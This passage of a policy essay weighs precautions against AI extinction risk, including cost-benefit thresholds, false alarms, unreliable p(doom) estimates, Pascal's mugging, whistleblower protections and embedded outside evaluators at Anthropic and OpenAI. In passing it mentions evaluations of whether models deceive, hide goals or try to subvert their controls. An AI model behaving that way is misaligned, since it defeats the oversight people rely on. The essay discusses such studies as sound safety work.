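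The result depends heavily on the value assigned to the loss. $100 trillion is far too low for human extinction, since 8 billion lives at $1 million each come to $8,000 trillion. With that figure, the ban is justified if the probability is above about 0.13%. But a ban could also lead to deaths, and C should include them. Cancer, for example, kills roughly 10 million people a year, so C would include those deaths if a ban delayed a cure by a year.

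People argue much more about p than about r, which can be just as uncertain. If a ban in one country let a more careless developer elsewhere take the lead, r would be negative, and the ban wouldn't be worth adopting even if it were free.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a harm that occurs after people decided not to act. Someone who acts on weaker evidence will have fewer misses but more false alarms, and only better evidence reduces both.

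In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger thezvi retells Scott Alexander's story of a security guard at a pillow shop that almost nobody robs. The guard comes to assume that every noise is the wind and stops checking. Suppose, with made-up figures, that he hears 1,000 noises in his career and one of them is a robber. If he ignores them all, he is right 99.9% of the time and the shop loses $20,000. If he checks them all at $5 each, he has 999 false alarms, but the shop spends only $5,000 and avoids the robbery. At $50 each, the checks would cost $50,000, so he should ignore the noises. To decide whether to check, he has to compare the cost of checking with the expected loss from a robbery, not just count how often he would be right.

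False alarms also make people less likely to respond next time. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A person who announces that each new AI model may end the world could similarly make people less likely to respond to later warnings. The effect is probably smaller when the recommended response is small, because people resent an unnecessary evacuation more than an unnecessary test.

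Early warnings are hard to avoid when nobody knows where the danger begins. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor objects that nobody knows whether it's safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, people will laugh at the doctor's warnings until the drug does harm.

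If a patient survives a dose, that refutes a doctor who said it would kill him, but not one who said only that it might be unsafe. Even the cautious doctor should become somewhat less worried about similar doses each time a patient survives. Likewise, a person who warns about AI should be able to say what they have learned from each model that proved harmless.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't decide whether to accept a hypothesis without considering how bad a mistake would be. Scientists can't be completely certain that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison, so they have to judge when the evidence is good enough. They should demand better evidence for that claim than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no faults. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

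Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in 2000 that the problem starts before researchers reach a conclusion, when they classify their evidence. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of which were borderline. Counting doubtful slides as tumours produces more false alarms, and counting them as healthy produces more misses. Someone testing an AI system faces the same choice when the system does something that might be deception or a mistake.

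Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do, since the same probability might make a batch of vaccine safe enough for animals but not for children. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the number is right, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. More recently, Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can mostly avoid such judgements by hedging, for example by giving a range.

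Jeffrey's advice seems better for anyone who publishes a p(doom). If a researcher raises her estimate because extinction would be terrible, and a government then multiplies that estimate by the size of the loss, the stakes are counted twice. Rudner's point applies better to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release.

Reassurances should meet the same standard as warnings. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. A reviewer can make this objection without believing the risk is high, because wrongly calling it very low could do serious harm.

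### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The threshold is useful only if someone can supply a probability. Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can estimate one reliably enough to justify government restrictions.

They consider three ways to support an estimate. The first is to use similar past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. The second is to use a model. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's farming. The risk from AI depends on inventions and politics, for which there is no such model. The third is personal judgement backed by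 a track record, but skill at predicting familiar events such as elections wouldn't make someone credible about an unprecedented one such as an alien landing.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates very rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

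Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the first rule, still more than anyone will ever answer. But this difficulty concerns probabilities below 1%, and higher ones can be tested with far fewer questions. If someone gives each of fifty unrelated events a 10% chance and none happens, that person is almost certainly exaggerating. The stronger part of their argument is that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about extinction.

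They also doubt that politicians can use the numbers sensibly. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think a government that restricts people's freedom should justify doing so with more than somebody's hunch. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

One reply is that ignorance doesn't make anything safe. Alexander argued this in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), responding to Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody could foresee the effects of AI and that people should "take the plunge". The fallacy, as he describes it, is to conclude "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that comforting.

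He argues that past cases don't help much here because people can choose which ones to count. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times and its predecessor has died out, which suggests a risk near 100%.

Alexander is wrong to add that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. That rule would give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone immortal" and "AI does neither", which adds up to 150%. A person with no information has no good number to offer, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to ask where a number came from.

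They never argue that AI is safe because its effects are unknown, so they don't commit the fallacy. But they do say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. When a reader asked in a comment how they could be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk, they promised to defend the claim in a later essay. The claim needs as much support as a warner's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. They also say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is reasonable for a ban but much less so for a rule that requires a company to give testers access.

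Another commenter pointed out that people give a p(doom) without saying what they assume others will do about the risk. Suppose astronomers expect an asteroid to miss Earth only because engineers will deflect it. The risk is then close to zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be a disaster. For AI, it's hard to describe the case where nobody does anything about safety, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them. Anyone using the threshold therefore needs the probability of extinction if the particular measure isn't taken, and warners rarely give that figure.

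Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that probabilities can help policymakers even when an event has no precedent. She discloses that she works for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Her case is stronger because governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to use numbers. A government that declines to pay for testing acts as if the risk were too low to justify the expense.

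The case for testing also doesn't depend on an exact probability. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38%, while Hubinger's estimate is more than 10%. In the invented example, testing is worth its cost at either figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore matters most for expensive measures such as bans, whose value varies greatly across that range.

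### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a short story. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, so the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him an enormous number of extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a chance he gives the offer of being real, the mugger can name a prize big enough to make the expected gain worth more than his wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

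The threshold has the same weakness, because a tiny probability p can justify any precaution if the loss L can be as large as anyone likes. Pascal's wager depends on an infinite prize, but this problem arises even with finite losses, so ruling out infinities won't fix it. A government could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, but then somebody could get a serious danger ignored by dividing it into a million scenarios, each too improbable to count.

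The comparison with Pascal's mugging, like the one with Pascal's wager, fails when the estimated risk is near 10%, because that is not a tiny probability. Cutting a 10% risk of extinction by a hundredth, to 9.9%, would save an average of 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive. Most people would refuse to play Russian roulette with a ten-chambered revolver, and their reasoning would not be a case of Pascal's mugging. Critics can still object that the 10% estimate lacks good evidence, but that objection doesn't depend on the probability being tiny.

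The worry about Pascal's mugging does apply if a campaigner asks for money to reduce the risk by one part in a trillion and justifies this by counting all the people who might ever live. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise this way of counting. A listener can check whether a proposal depends on it by leaving future generations out of the loss and seeing if the proposal is still worth its cost.

### Employees who speak up

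Better evidence would reduce both misses and false alarms, and much of the evidence about AI is inside the companies. In a 2024 letter called "A Right to Warn", a group of current and former employees asked AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns, and to let them report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks to officials or within the company, but it wouldn't cover a warning posted on X.

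In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, employees will probably talk less if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired.

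Legal protection makes speaking out less risky for employees, so a protected disclosure is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation like Daniel Kokotajlo's. The protection still seems worthwhile, because an official who can read the internal documents doesn't need to guess whether the employee is sincere.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 both leading companies promised to admit outside evaluators. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would give them access like an employee's and let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

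By early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports.

Anthropic has since come closer to its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, but no access to customer data or the design of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks,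 needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, was a poor choice for independence. The consulting firm already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay it for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

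OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.

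None of the assessors has access to the company's internal messages, and they can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four studies will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). So far, though, the studies are short and narrow, which is not what Altman promised.

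An earlier METR project, separate from the promised programme, shows some of what such access can achieve. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These findings are direct evidence from outside the company about recursive self-improvement, the step that Jacob Coxon fears most.

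But readers can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show others how to go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Helping others go faster would be dangerous if the warnings are right, but this argument also gives Anthropic a convenient reason to protect its trade secrets.

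A reader must therefore trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they are relying on its word.

Even full access wouldn't settle whether AI could cause human extinction. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very difficult to use a test to learn much about how a model will behave outside the test (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

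### Joint studies and a warning office

Adversarial collaborations, in which opponents design a study together, work best when there are data to examine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had published conflicting results on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. In 2023, with a colleague as referee, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people. The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration on AI had no such data, and its two sides still disagreed at the end. Narrower topics look more promising. People who disagree about extinction could agree on an experiment to test whether models hide their goals, and write down beforehand how much each result would change their minds.

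In *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy propose a National Warning Office, a small White House team that would search for serious warnings no department is handling and have them examined.

Such an office could collect data that their Cassandra Coefficient lacks on how often high-scoring warnings turn out to be false. It would record every warning it received, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. This would take decades, and it would work only if the office published its rejections too.

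The staff would also have to balance the risk of missing a real danger against the risk of raising a false alarm. They will forward too many warnings if everyone blames them for a missed disaster, and too few if the president mocks them for false alarms. Since the office would be in the White House, a president who didn't want to hear about a danger could ignore the office or close it, so it would need to be required to report to Congress as well.
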